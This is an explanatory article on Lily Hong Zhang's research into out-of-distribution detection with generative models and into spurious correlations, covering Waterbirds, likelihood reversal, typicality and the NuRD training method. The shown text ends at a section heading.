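# Lily Hong Zhang's earlier research on out-of-distribution detection and spurious correlations

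## What problems did Lily Hong Zhang's doctoral research address?

Lily Hong Zhang is a machine learning researcher who completed her doctorate at New York University's Center for Data Science in 2025. Much of her doctoral research concerns why models that are accurate on inputs resembling their training data can be inaccurate on other inputs. A model in everyday use will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data, and it will usually return an answer anyway, often with high confidence.

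Some of Zhang's papers are about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution) or from a different one. Others are about spurious correlations, which are relationships between a misleading cue and the correct answer that hold in the training data but may change elsewhere. A bird classifier can face both problems. Someone may give it a photograph of an object that is not a bird, or it may have learned to classify the background instead of the bird.

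### Career

Zhang graduated in 2017 from Harvard College, where she studied statistics and computer science. She then worked on machine learning for text at two start-ups, Indico Data Solutions and Gamalon, according to her NYU Center for Data Science profile, *Lily Zhang*. The profile also lists her doctoral advisers, Rajesh Ranganath and Kyle Cranmer, and her DeepMind Fellowship. She was in the third year of her doctorate in February 2023, according to her conference biography, *Lily Zhang*, so she probably began in 2020. Ranganath, her main collaborator, also lists out-of-distribution detection among his interests on his home page, *Rajesh Ranganath*.

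According to its abstract, her dissertation, *A Probabilistic Perspective on the Reliability and Alignment of Generative Models* (2025), has two parts. The first covers the failures of generative models at out-of-distribution detection, then ways of finetuning language models and related models. The second applies the lessons about detection to particle physics and presents neural networks for analysing single-cell data.

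By 2025 Zhang was also doing research at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists her at both NYU and FAIR. The paper, to which she and Smitha Milli contributed equally, presents a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. She has since left for Google DeepMind, where she is a research scientist working on post-training (the later stages of training) for the Gemini models, according to *Lily Zhang*, her undated profile on the website of Harvard's Mather House.

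### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test for spurious correlations, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) explains, the birds come from one collection of photographs (Caltech-UCSD Birds) and the scenes behind them from another (Places). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In the test set each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts:

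| | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test images it is right exactly half the time, which is worse than always answering "landbird" (78%).

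The background here is a nuisance, meaning a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define spurious correlations as relationships between label and input that are prone to change between training and test. For a label $y$ (the type of bird), a nuisance $z$ (the background) and an input $x$ (the image), they write

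$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid z, y).$$

Only the middle factor has the subscript $D$, which marks the setting that the data come from. A change of setting therefore affects only how often each background appears with each type of bird, not the proportion of waterbirds or what a given bird on a given background looks like. The Waterbirds dataset fits this description closely. The chance of water behind a waterbird falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, while the proportion of waterbirds barely changes, from 23% to 22%.

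A spurious correlation therefore cannot be identified from the training data alone. Within a single dataset, the relationship between background and bird is fixed, and using it improves predictions. People usually discover the problem by comparing several datasets, or because they already know that backgrounds do not make a bird a waterbird. Composite photographs are artificial, but Puli and colleagues also give natural examples. Directors' names in film reviews correlate with praise during the years when those directors make popular films. In chest X-rays, the way a hospital collects its images can leave subtle traces that correlate with pneumonia but have nothing to do with the lungs. Datasets rarely record these traces, and neural networks learn them easily.

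### Bishop's proposal

If the bird classifier receives a photograph of a boat, both of its possible answers are wrong, however accurate it is on birds. The user needs a warning that the photograph belongs to neither class.

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treated this as an obstacle to using neural networks in industry. Operators found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. Bishop described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tried it on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers took a simple method from this paper. They estimate the distribution of the training inputs, then flag any new input that has a low likelihood under it.

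In the OOD literature, likelihood means the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, that a distribution or a model assigns to an input. (Statisticians normally use the word for a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed.) If $p_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the distribution, the detector flags an input $x$ when $\log p_\theta(x) < k$, for some threshold $k$. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability or density. For a distribution of bird photographs, the support includes pictures that nobody has taken yet. If the support does not include boats, a perfect model would assign every picture of a boat a likelihood of zero, and the detector would flag them all.

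Raising the threshold flags more OOD inputs but also more in-distribution ones. Researchers therefore compare detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the proportion of OOD inputs flagged against the proportion of in-distribution inputs flagged by mistake, over all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that this area is also a probability. For OOD detection, it is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A figure below 50% means the detector tends to rank the two in the wrong order.

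Bishop's method depends on a good estimate of the distribution, which is hard to get for images because even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data, seemed to provide that estimate. In the slides of a talk to physicists, *Understanding and Mitigating Failures in Anomaly Detection*, Zhang (2024) moves directly from Bishop's paper to the image models of 2016 to 2018, which could generate convincing pictures. Several kinds could also score how probable a given picture was.

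### House numbers more likely than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether those scores were suitable for this purpose in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019. Their main experiments used Glow, a flow-based model. A flow converts an image into simple random noise through steps whose reversibility allows it to compute the image's likelihood exactly.

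They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and computed likelihoods for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher likelihood.

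| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Images from the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

In both rows, the likelihoods are in the wrong order. The model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than it assigned new CIFAR-10 images, and higher even than its own training images, which averaged 3.386 bits per dimension. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is just over one bit per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits across an image's 3,072 values. A typical house number was therefore roughly $2^{3300}$ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. A detector that flags low likelihoods would accept the house numbers and flag the animals and vehicles,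 so its AUROC on such a pair is below 50%.

Several checks suggested the result was not an accident. Histograms showed the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images were not distorting the averages. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder behaved the same way. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time, while the variational autoencoder describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables and only approximates their likelihood. Glow also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers when it was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on the much more varied photographs of ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images too, though by a modest margin. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

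The effect does not hold in reverse, however. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. So these models do not always favour unfamiliar data, and a detector that works on one pair of datasets can fail when the two are swapped. House numbers seem to be easy images to encode in general. The model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for them, only a third of a bit less than the model trained on CIFAR-10.

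They advised against using these likelihoods to identify familiar inputs until the behaviour was better understood. They did not settle whether the problem came from the models or from Bishop's method. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) addressed that question in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* and attributed the problem to the models' errors in estimating the distribution.

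### A boat on the water

Another way to detect the boat is to use the bird classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Detectors that use a classifier's outputs or internal features do much better than generative models on many image tasks. But they depend on what the classifier has learned, so the spurious correlations Zhang studied can also affect out-of-distribution detection.

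If the classifier relies mostly on the background, it gives nearly the same output for a boat on water as for a duck on water, labeling both "waterbird" with high confidence. The detector then fails to flag the boat. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such a picture a shared-nuisance OOD input because it combines a new kind of object with a familiar nuisance, here the water background. A photograph of a chair indoors would be easier to detect because its background is also unfamiliar. They argue that the harder case is the common one in practice. For example, when a factory inspects its products for defects, the camera photographs the defective ones on the same factory floor as the good ones.

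*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) had already shown that spurious correlations in the training data make OOD detection harder. Zhang and Ranganath confirmed this on coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA. As they strengthened the correlation between nuisance and label, the baseline's AUROC on shared-nuisance inputs fell, in some cases to 50% or lower. The exact figures call for some caution because the Waterbirds results vary with the random seed used to generate the dataset.

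It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from backgrounds. *Position*, a paper on using supervised classifiers for OOD detection, describes a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently even without a misleading background. On this view, a classifier that has learned only to tell its known classes apart cannot be expected to recognise something outside them, so removing its reliance on nuisances would solve only part of the problem.

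Newer detectors have not solved the nuisance problem either. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (NeurIPS 2025) still describes existing methods as often vulnerable to spurious correlations. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses Waterbirds as a test for misleading backgrounds.

### Papers

Six of Zhang's papers concern unfamiliar inputs and misleading cues, and Ranganath co-authored all of them. The order of authors comes from *Lily H. Zhang*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. In machine learning, the first author has usually led the work. Her papers on finetuning and preference learning begin in 2024.

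- **2021, lead author:** *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, at the ICML conference.
- **2022, co-author:** *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, at ICLR. Aahlad Puli led this paper, which first appeared as a preprint in July 2021.
- **2023, lead author:** *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, at the AAAI conference.
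- **2023, co-author:** *When More is Less*, at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. Rhys Compton led this study of how adding datasets can introduce spurious correlations.
- **2023, co-author:** *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, at NeurIPS. Puli led this one too, on how ordinary training methods themselves encourage shortcuts.
- **2024, apparently joint lead author:** *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning*, in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. Abhijith Gandrakota is the first author, but the slides by Zhang put an asterisk beside both their names, the usual mark of equal contribution.

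## Why do generative models fail to recognise unfamiliar images?

There are two possible reasons why the models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers such high likelihoods. House numbers may have a high likelihood under the distribution the training photographs came from, in which case Bishop's method would fail even with a perfect model. Or they may have a high likelihood only under the model, because it learned the distribution incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the model, but they first ask more generally how good a detector could be if its designers knew the training distribution exactly.

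### Every detector has a blind spot

Zhang and her co-authors treat detection as a hypothesis test on a single input. The detector computes a score $\phi(x)$, such as the log-likelihood, and flags the input if the score falls in a rejection region. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any in-distribution $P$ and (under a mild condition) any score, there is a different distribution $Q$ against which the detector is no better than guessing. It flags the same proportion of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$ at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

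The proof constructs $Q$. Sort all inputs into groups that share a score. Within a group, pick some of the inputs, call them $A$, and shift probability from $A$ to the rest of the group:

$$q(x \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{C}\begin{cases}\lambda\, p(x \mid \phi) & \text{if } x \in A\\ p(x \mid \phi) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Q$ differs from $P$ because inputs in $A$ are now rarer. But each group keeps its total probability, so the scores have the same distribution as before, and the score is all the detector uses.

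The proof requires the score to give more than one image the same value, so that probability can be shifted among those images. Practical scores do this, since they reduce an image's 3,072 numbers to one. The proof would not apply to a score that gave every possible image its own value, but such a score would not be much safer. If the out-distribution consisted only of the image with the median score, the AUROC would still be about 50%.

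A two-dimensional example makes this easier to picture. Let $P$ be a standard Gaussian, a round cloud of points centred on the origin, and let the score be $\log p(x)$, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Zhang and colleagues build two out-distributions from it:

- $Q$ takes points from $P$ and flips the sign of the second coordinate in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so that every point ends up in one of the other two quarters.
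- $R$ moves each point to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ while keeping its distance from the origin.

The three distributions look completely different on a plot, but their scores are identically distributed, so a likelihood detector cannot separate them even though it uses the true density.

Proposition 1 shows that each score fails against some out-distribution. That out-distribution can differ from score to score, so the proposition does not show that house numbers, or any other images people care about, are undetectable. In the example, the score $|x_1 - x_2|$ detects $R$ perfectly, because it is zero for every point of $R$ and almost never zero for a point of $P$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify the relevant out-distributions before they can call one detector better than another.

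### The typical set hypothesis

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered an explanation that applies even if the model is right. In high dimensions, the points with the highest density may almost never occur. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, because there is far more volume there. The paper illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though no sample looks like it. For images with 3,072 values, samples lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre, and the log-density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by about $d/2$, or 1,536.

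The typical set consists of the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average value, the entropy $H(P)$. For a single image the condition is

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H(P) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

The textbook definition concerns long sequences of independent draws. In the Gaussian example, the dimensions of one image serve as the sequence. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy from the training images and flag inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the average. On this account, house numbers, like the grey image, have high density but lie in a region with almost no total probability. That would also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate them.

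Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, but later papers applied the idea to the true data distribution, and Zhang and colleagues dispute that later version. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, supported the later version by fitting an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Its likelihoods gave an AUROC of only 2% on house numbers. But when they used the same Gaussian to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors looked like white noise, the AUROC was 95%. They concluded that likelihood can fail even when the model is not badly wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs and gives every possible picture some density. The reversal is evidently not limited to deep networks, but it might still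 disappear with a correct model.

### Objections to the hypothesis

If images of house numbers have high likelihood under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, they must lie within its support. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and describe what it would imply.

No detector can be perfect if both distributions can produce the same image, because nobody can say for certain which one it came from. This is true of digital images, but the unavoidable error might be tiny. In the Gaussian example, a detector that rejected everything near the grey image would almost never reject a genuine sample. For continuous distributions, the claim can fail. $R$ lies entirely inside the support of $P$, but checking whether $x_1 = x_2$ separates them without error, because $P$ has zero probability of producing a point exactly on that line.

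This also means that a wrong model could detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the true one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating $P$ from a known $Q$ is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. A model whose density is proportional to that ratio would be a wrong estimate of $P$ but a better detector than $p(x)$. This cannot happen if the supports of $P$ and $Q$ are disjoint, because the true density already separates them perfectly.

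To show this in practice, they needed a case where they knew the true distribution, so they treated an existing Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the truth. "In-distribution" then meant whatever that model generates. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 passes through the data. The smaller model fit new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true model. But with CelebA faces as the out-distribution, the smaller model had a higher AUROC, 98% against 96%, because its errors lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the in-distribution samples.

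The gap is two percentage points on one pair of datasets, so the result only shows that the effect can occur. It is also unclear whether this should trouble supporters of the hypothesis, who already think raw likelihood is the wrong score. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) has since reported a similar result with real training data, finding that partly trained flow models match fully trained ones at OOD detection and mostly beat them.

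Their remaining objection is that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for a long run of flips contains the sequences with about 75% heads. It excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most probable one. (For 100 flips, it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads.) Replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so small size and high probability cannot be the reason to prefer the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues also note that it is not the smallest set of high probability. Someone could still have a reason to exclude all heads, for example if a faulty coin-flipping machine tends to get stuck. But that is a belief about the out-distribution, which a detector's designer has to supply according to Proposition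 1.

### How a nearly perfect model can fail

The alternative explanation is estimation error, a difference between the model's learned distribution and the true one. This seems hard to reconcile with models that generate convincing pictures and never produce a house number. Zhang and colleagues address this objection with a small calculation.

Suppose $P$ has $10^6$ equally likely elements and $Q$ has $10^4$ elements, none of them in $P$. A perfect model gives each element of $P$ a probability of $10^{-6}$. Now suppose the model moves 1% of the total probability from $P$ to $Q$ and spreads it evenly. The results are:

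| | Perfect model | Model with 1% misplaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of each element of $P$ | $10^{-6}$ | $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Probability of each element of $Q$ | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Log-likelihood of each element of $P$ | −13.8155 | −13.8255 |

The model now assigns every element of $Q$ a higher probability than any element of $P$, so the AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. But the log-likelihood of in-distribution data has hardly changed, and 99% of the model's samples still come from $P$. If $Q$ had only 100 elements, misplacing 0.01% of the probability would be enough to cause the same drop in AUROC.

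This can explain the real failures only if the set of possible house-number images is much smaller than the set of possible CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one. The original Glow results allow a rough check. The model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for them, which suggests at most about $2^{6300}$ typical house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits per dimension for the same kind of image, which gives each one a probability of about $2^{-7300}$. Their total probability under the CIFAR-10 model is therefore roughly $2^{-1000}$, so a model can assign a relatively high probability to each house-number image and still almost never generate one.

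Model error could also explain why the typicality test works. If errors in the model give unfamiliar images unusually high likelihoods, a detector that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whether or not the typical set has any deeper importance. The test's successes therefore don't show which explanation is correct.

To test whether existing models could avoid the error, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST in two ways, five times each. The first was ordinary maximum likelihood. The second, negative training, raised the likelihood of clothing while lowering the likelihood of MNIST digits.

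| Training | Log-likelihood of new clothing images | AUROC, clothing against digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 | 9.7% |
| Negative training | −1562 | 100.0% |

This training lowered the log-likelihood by 12 units out of about 1,550. However, it used the same out-distribution as the test, so the result is no evidence that the model would recognise any other kind of unfamiliar image. The result does show that this architecture can represent a distribution that fits clothing well and gives digits low likelihood, although ordinary training does not produce it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination of architecture and objective is responsible. Maximum likelihood severely penalises a model that gives a training image almost no probability, so with limited data it favours distributions that are too spread out. They also cite 2020 work by Schirrmeister and colleagues,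 who replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones and got better detection but worse likelihoods.

### Do the supports really overlap?

The argument for estimation error rests on the assumption that datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption untestable, but defend it by saying that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws.

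Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reject it. Their own argument is that density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the inputs, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

so it falls where $f$ stretches the space and rises where $f$ squeezes it. No information is lost, but the ranking can change completely. They prove that for a distribution with positive density everywhere, a suitable $f$ can produce almost any ranking one likes. Pixel values are only one possible encoding, and nobody chose them to make unusual images have low density.

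Zhang and colleagues reply that re-encoding cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one, so inputs outside the support cannot end up with a higher density than in-distribution inputs. In the 2021 version of their paper, Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so the supports overlap.

I think this answer​ is only partly successful.

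Slight noise breaks the strict proof that re-encoding is harmless, but noise alone would not produce the reversal. House numbers are far from any picture of a frog or a truck in pixel space, so their density there would still be tiny. The disagreement is over how high the true density is at a house number, which nobody can measure from 50,000 training images.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues computed likelihoods on the internal features of pre-trained networks instead of on pixels, and matched the best existing detectors. Likelihood can therefore work as a score, as Zhang and colleagues maintain, but how the images are encoded matters a great deal.

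### Thin regions of high density

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) agree in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are probably disjoint. Their explanation is based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining the same kind of image. Simple images have fewer such directions, so a model can place them in an extremely thin region where the density is high but the total probability is negligible.

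Their toy model represents the in-distribution data as a flat disc in three-dimensional space and the OOD data as a needle. Suppose both are 1 unit wide in their long directions and 0.0001 in their thin ones, and only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. The density at the centre of the needle is still about ten times that at the centre of the disc. This also explains why the failure occurs when the OOD images are simpler than the training images and not the other way round.

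Kamkari and colleagues say that poor model fit as an explanation is inconsistent with their results, because their models also gave OOD images higher likelihoods than the models' own samples. But the calculation with $10^6$ and $10^4$ elements predicts the same result, because nearly all of the faulty model's samples come from $P$, and each is less likely than any element of $Q$. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that a good model can depart from the true distribution in a region of small volume, which is estimation error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, and the geometric one adds a reason why the error favours simple images.

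It also led to a working detector, which flags an image if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) instead run a newer kind of flow model backwards to turn an image into noise, then check whether the noise looks like independent draws from a Gaussian. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-distribution. "Two-sided likelihood" means the typicality test or a close variant.

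| Model | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Proposed detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multivariate Gaussian (Wang and colleagues) | 2% | 76% | 95% |
| PixelCNN++ (Wang and colleagues) | 16% | 69% | 83% |
| Normalising flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.3% | – | 93.6% |
| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) | 6.4% | – | 94.4% |
| Flow-matching model (Bomatter and colleagues) | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |

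Better generative models have not removed the reversal. The models contain enough information to recognise house numbers, but the likelihood does not preserve it. Other pairs of datasets remain hard, and with CelebA faces in place of house numbers, the flow-based detectors of Kamkari and colleagues and of Bomatter and colleagues reach only 65.5% and 67.1%. Typicality also has a drawback that does not show in the averages. Bomatter and colleagues found that it ranked CIFAR-10's own pictures with plain backgrounds as the most unusual images.

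Researchers have not settled on one explanation. A review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), still attributes the failure to typicality and to likelihood's sensitivity to directions in which the data barely vary.

### What a detector can learn from training data

Even if the supports are disjoint, a detector has to learn where they lie from a finite sample. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is impossible without restrictions on the possible distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out which restrictions are enough.

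Disjoint supports alone do not guarantee that a model can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Any number of samples is consistent with many different in-distributions, and a region that is safe to accept under one may belong to the out-distribution under another. If a proportion $\alpha$ of the inputs are OOD, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case, which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. So under Zhang and colleagues' assumption of disjoint supports, a perfect model could detect every OOD input, but no amount of data is guaranteed to produce a good enough model.

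Detection becomes learnable if the two supports are at least a known distance $\tau$ apart. The learner accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example. This never includes an OOD input, and the accepted region grows to cover the in-distribution as data accumulate. Disjoint supports also suffice if either distribution has a density that changes smoothly enough, with a known limit on how fast. The number of examples needed generally depends on the distribution and has no fixed bound, but a bound exists if the in-distribution's support also has a known maximum size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real datasets have properties like these.

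Unlabelled data collected after deployment do not solve this problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contains another impossibility result, for detectors that recalibrate themselves on incoming data without labels. If familiar inputs are gradually changing while unfamiliar ones are also arriving, it is impossible to determine from the unlabelled data which of the two caused a shift in the scores.

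## How can a classifier avoid misleading cues, and does that help it detect new objects?

In her 2024 talk to physicists, Zhang argues that maximum likelihood gives little priority to the information that matters most for detection. Suppose a model learns the joint distribution of images $x$ and their classes $y$. Its average loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(y)].$$

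With $K$ equally common classes, the class accounts for only $\log K$ of the loss. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 that is 3.3 bits, whereas the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 10,600 bits to encode a typical test image. Nearly all of the loss therefore concerns the details of the picture, where small estimation errors can ruin detection. Zhang's alternative is to train a representation, the internal features that a network computes before its output, to distinguish the classes. But an ordinary classifier's representation will include the background if the background helps to predict the class, so the training has to change too.

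### Nuisance-Randomized Distillation

In a paper on nuisance-induced spurious correlations, Puli, Zhang and colleagues developed Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), a method for training classifiers to avoid misleading cues. NuRD uses the nuisance during training but does not need it afterwards.

NuRD begins by making label and nuisance independent. The simplest way is reweighting, which multiplies each training image's contribution to the loss by

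$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 90% of each appear on the matching background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 100 waterbirds, the 90 on water now count as 50 images and the 10 on land also count as 50, so the background no longer predicts the bird. However, this can put most of the weight on a few images. In the standard Waterbirds training set, the formula would put about three-quarters of the waterbirds' total weight on 56 photographs.

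If the dataset records the background, $p(y \mid z)$ comes from counting how often each label appears with each background. If not, part of the image, such as its border, can serve as the nuisance, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from that part alone.

Reweighting is enough if each feature of the image depends on either the bird or the background, but it can fail if a feature mixes the two. In one of Puli and colleagues' simulations, the label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the nuisance $z$ averages $-a$ when $y = 0$ and $a$ when $y = 1$. The classifier receives two features:

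$$x_1 = y - z + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + z + \text{noise},$$

with far more noise in $x_1$. The average of $x_2$ differs between the classes by $1 + 2a$. This difference is 2 in the training data, where $a = 0.5$, and 1 after reweighting, so a classifier trained on the reweighted data will still use $x_2$. In the test data, where $a = -0.9$, the difference is −0.8, and $x_2$ points to the wrong class. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is safe because the nuisance cancels out.

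The distillation step looks for representations like that sum. Once the representation $r(x)$ is known, the nuisance should give no further information about the label in the reweighted data. The feature $x_2$ fails this condition, because anyone who knows $y + z$ can estimate $y$ better after learning $z$. In practice NuRD uses a stricter condition, that $r(x)$ and $y$ together are independent of $z$, which stops training from getting stuck on features of the background. It maximises

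$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. An additional network, the critic, estimates it by learning to tell real combinations of $r(x)$, $y$ and $z$ from combinations with a randomly drawn $z$.

Puli and colleagues prove that, however the relationship between nuisance and label changes, a predictor using any representation that meets the original condition does at least as well as one that uses only the class frequencies. Among these representations, the one most informative about the label in the randomised data is the best in every such setting. The guarantee is about expected log-likelihood, not accuracy, and it assumes that the distributions are known exactly. It also requires every nuisance to occur with every label, which matters in practice.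 *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* shows that most of the methods it compares do worse on Waterbirds when the training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

The table compares the reweighting form of NuRD with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training to minimise average error. In each experiment, the test data reversed the relationship between nuisance and label.

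| Test accuracy | ERM | NuRD | Reference point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 39% | 58% | 62% using $x_1 + x_2$ |
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 75%, the best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | 90% after training on balanced data |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 50% by guessing |

The chest X-ray experiment is the closest to a real application. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection (MIMIC) and 90% of the healthy ones from another (CheXpert). ERM was right on 89% of held-out images with the same pattern, but did worse than guessing when the pattern was reversed. For NuRD, the nuisance was a four-pixel border, showing no lung, around each 32 by 32 image. Cropping the border would not have solved the problem, because a scanner leaves traces across the whole image. NuRD instead uses the border to work out which images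 need more weight. It reached 61% accuracy on the reversed pattern, which is a large improvement but far too low for diagnosis, and there is no reference model to show what accuracy was achievable.

Another version of NuRD generates new images with randomised nuisances instead of reweighting the existing ones. It reached only 41% on the X-rays, and on Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) returns to the idea, using prompts to create variants of the training photographs in different settings.

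Both versions require someone to specify the nuisance. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) instead start from knowledge of the object. They corrupt the parts of the input that carry its meaning, then train a model on what is left. Any remaining ability to predict the label must come from nuisances, so the model's predictions can guide the correction.

### Shortcuts despite a perfect feature

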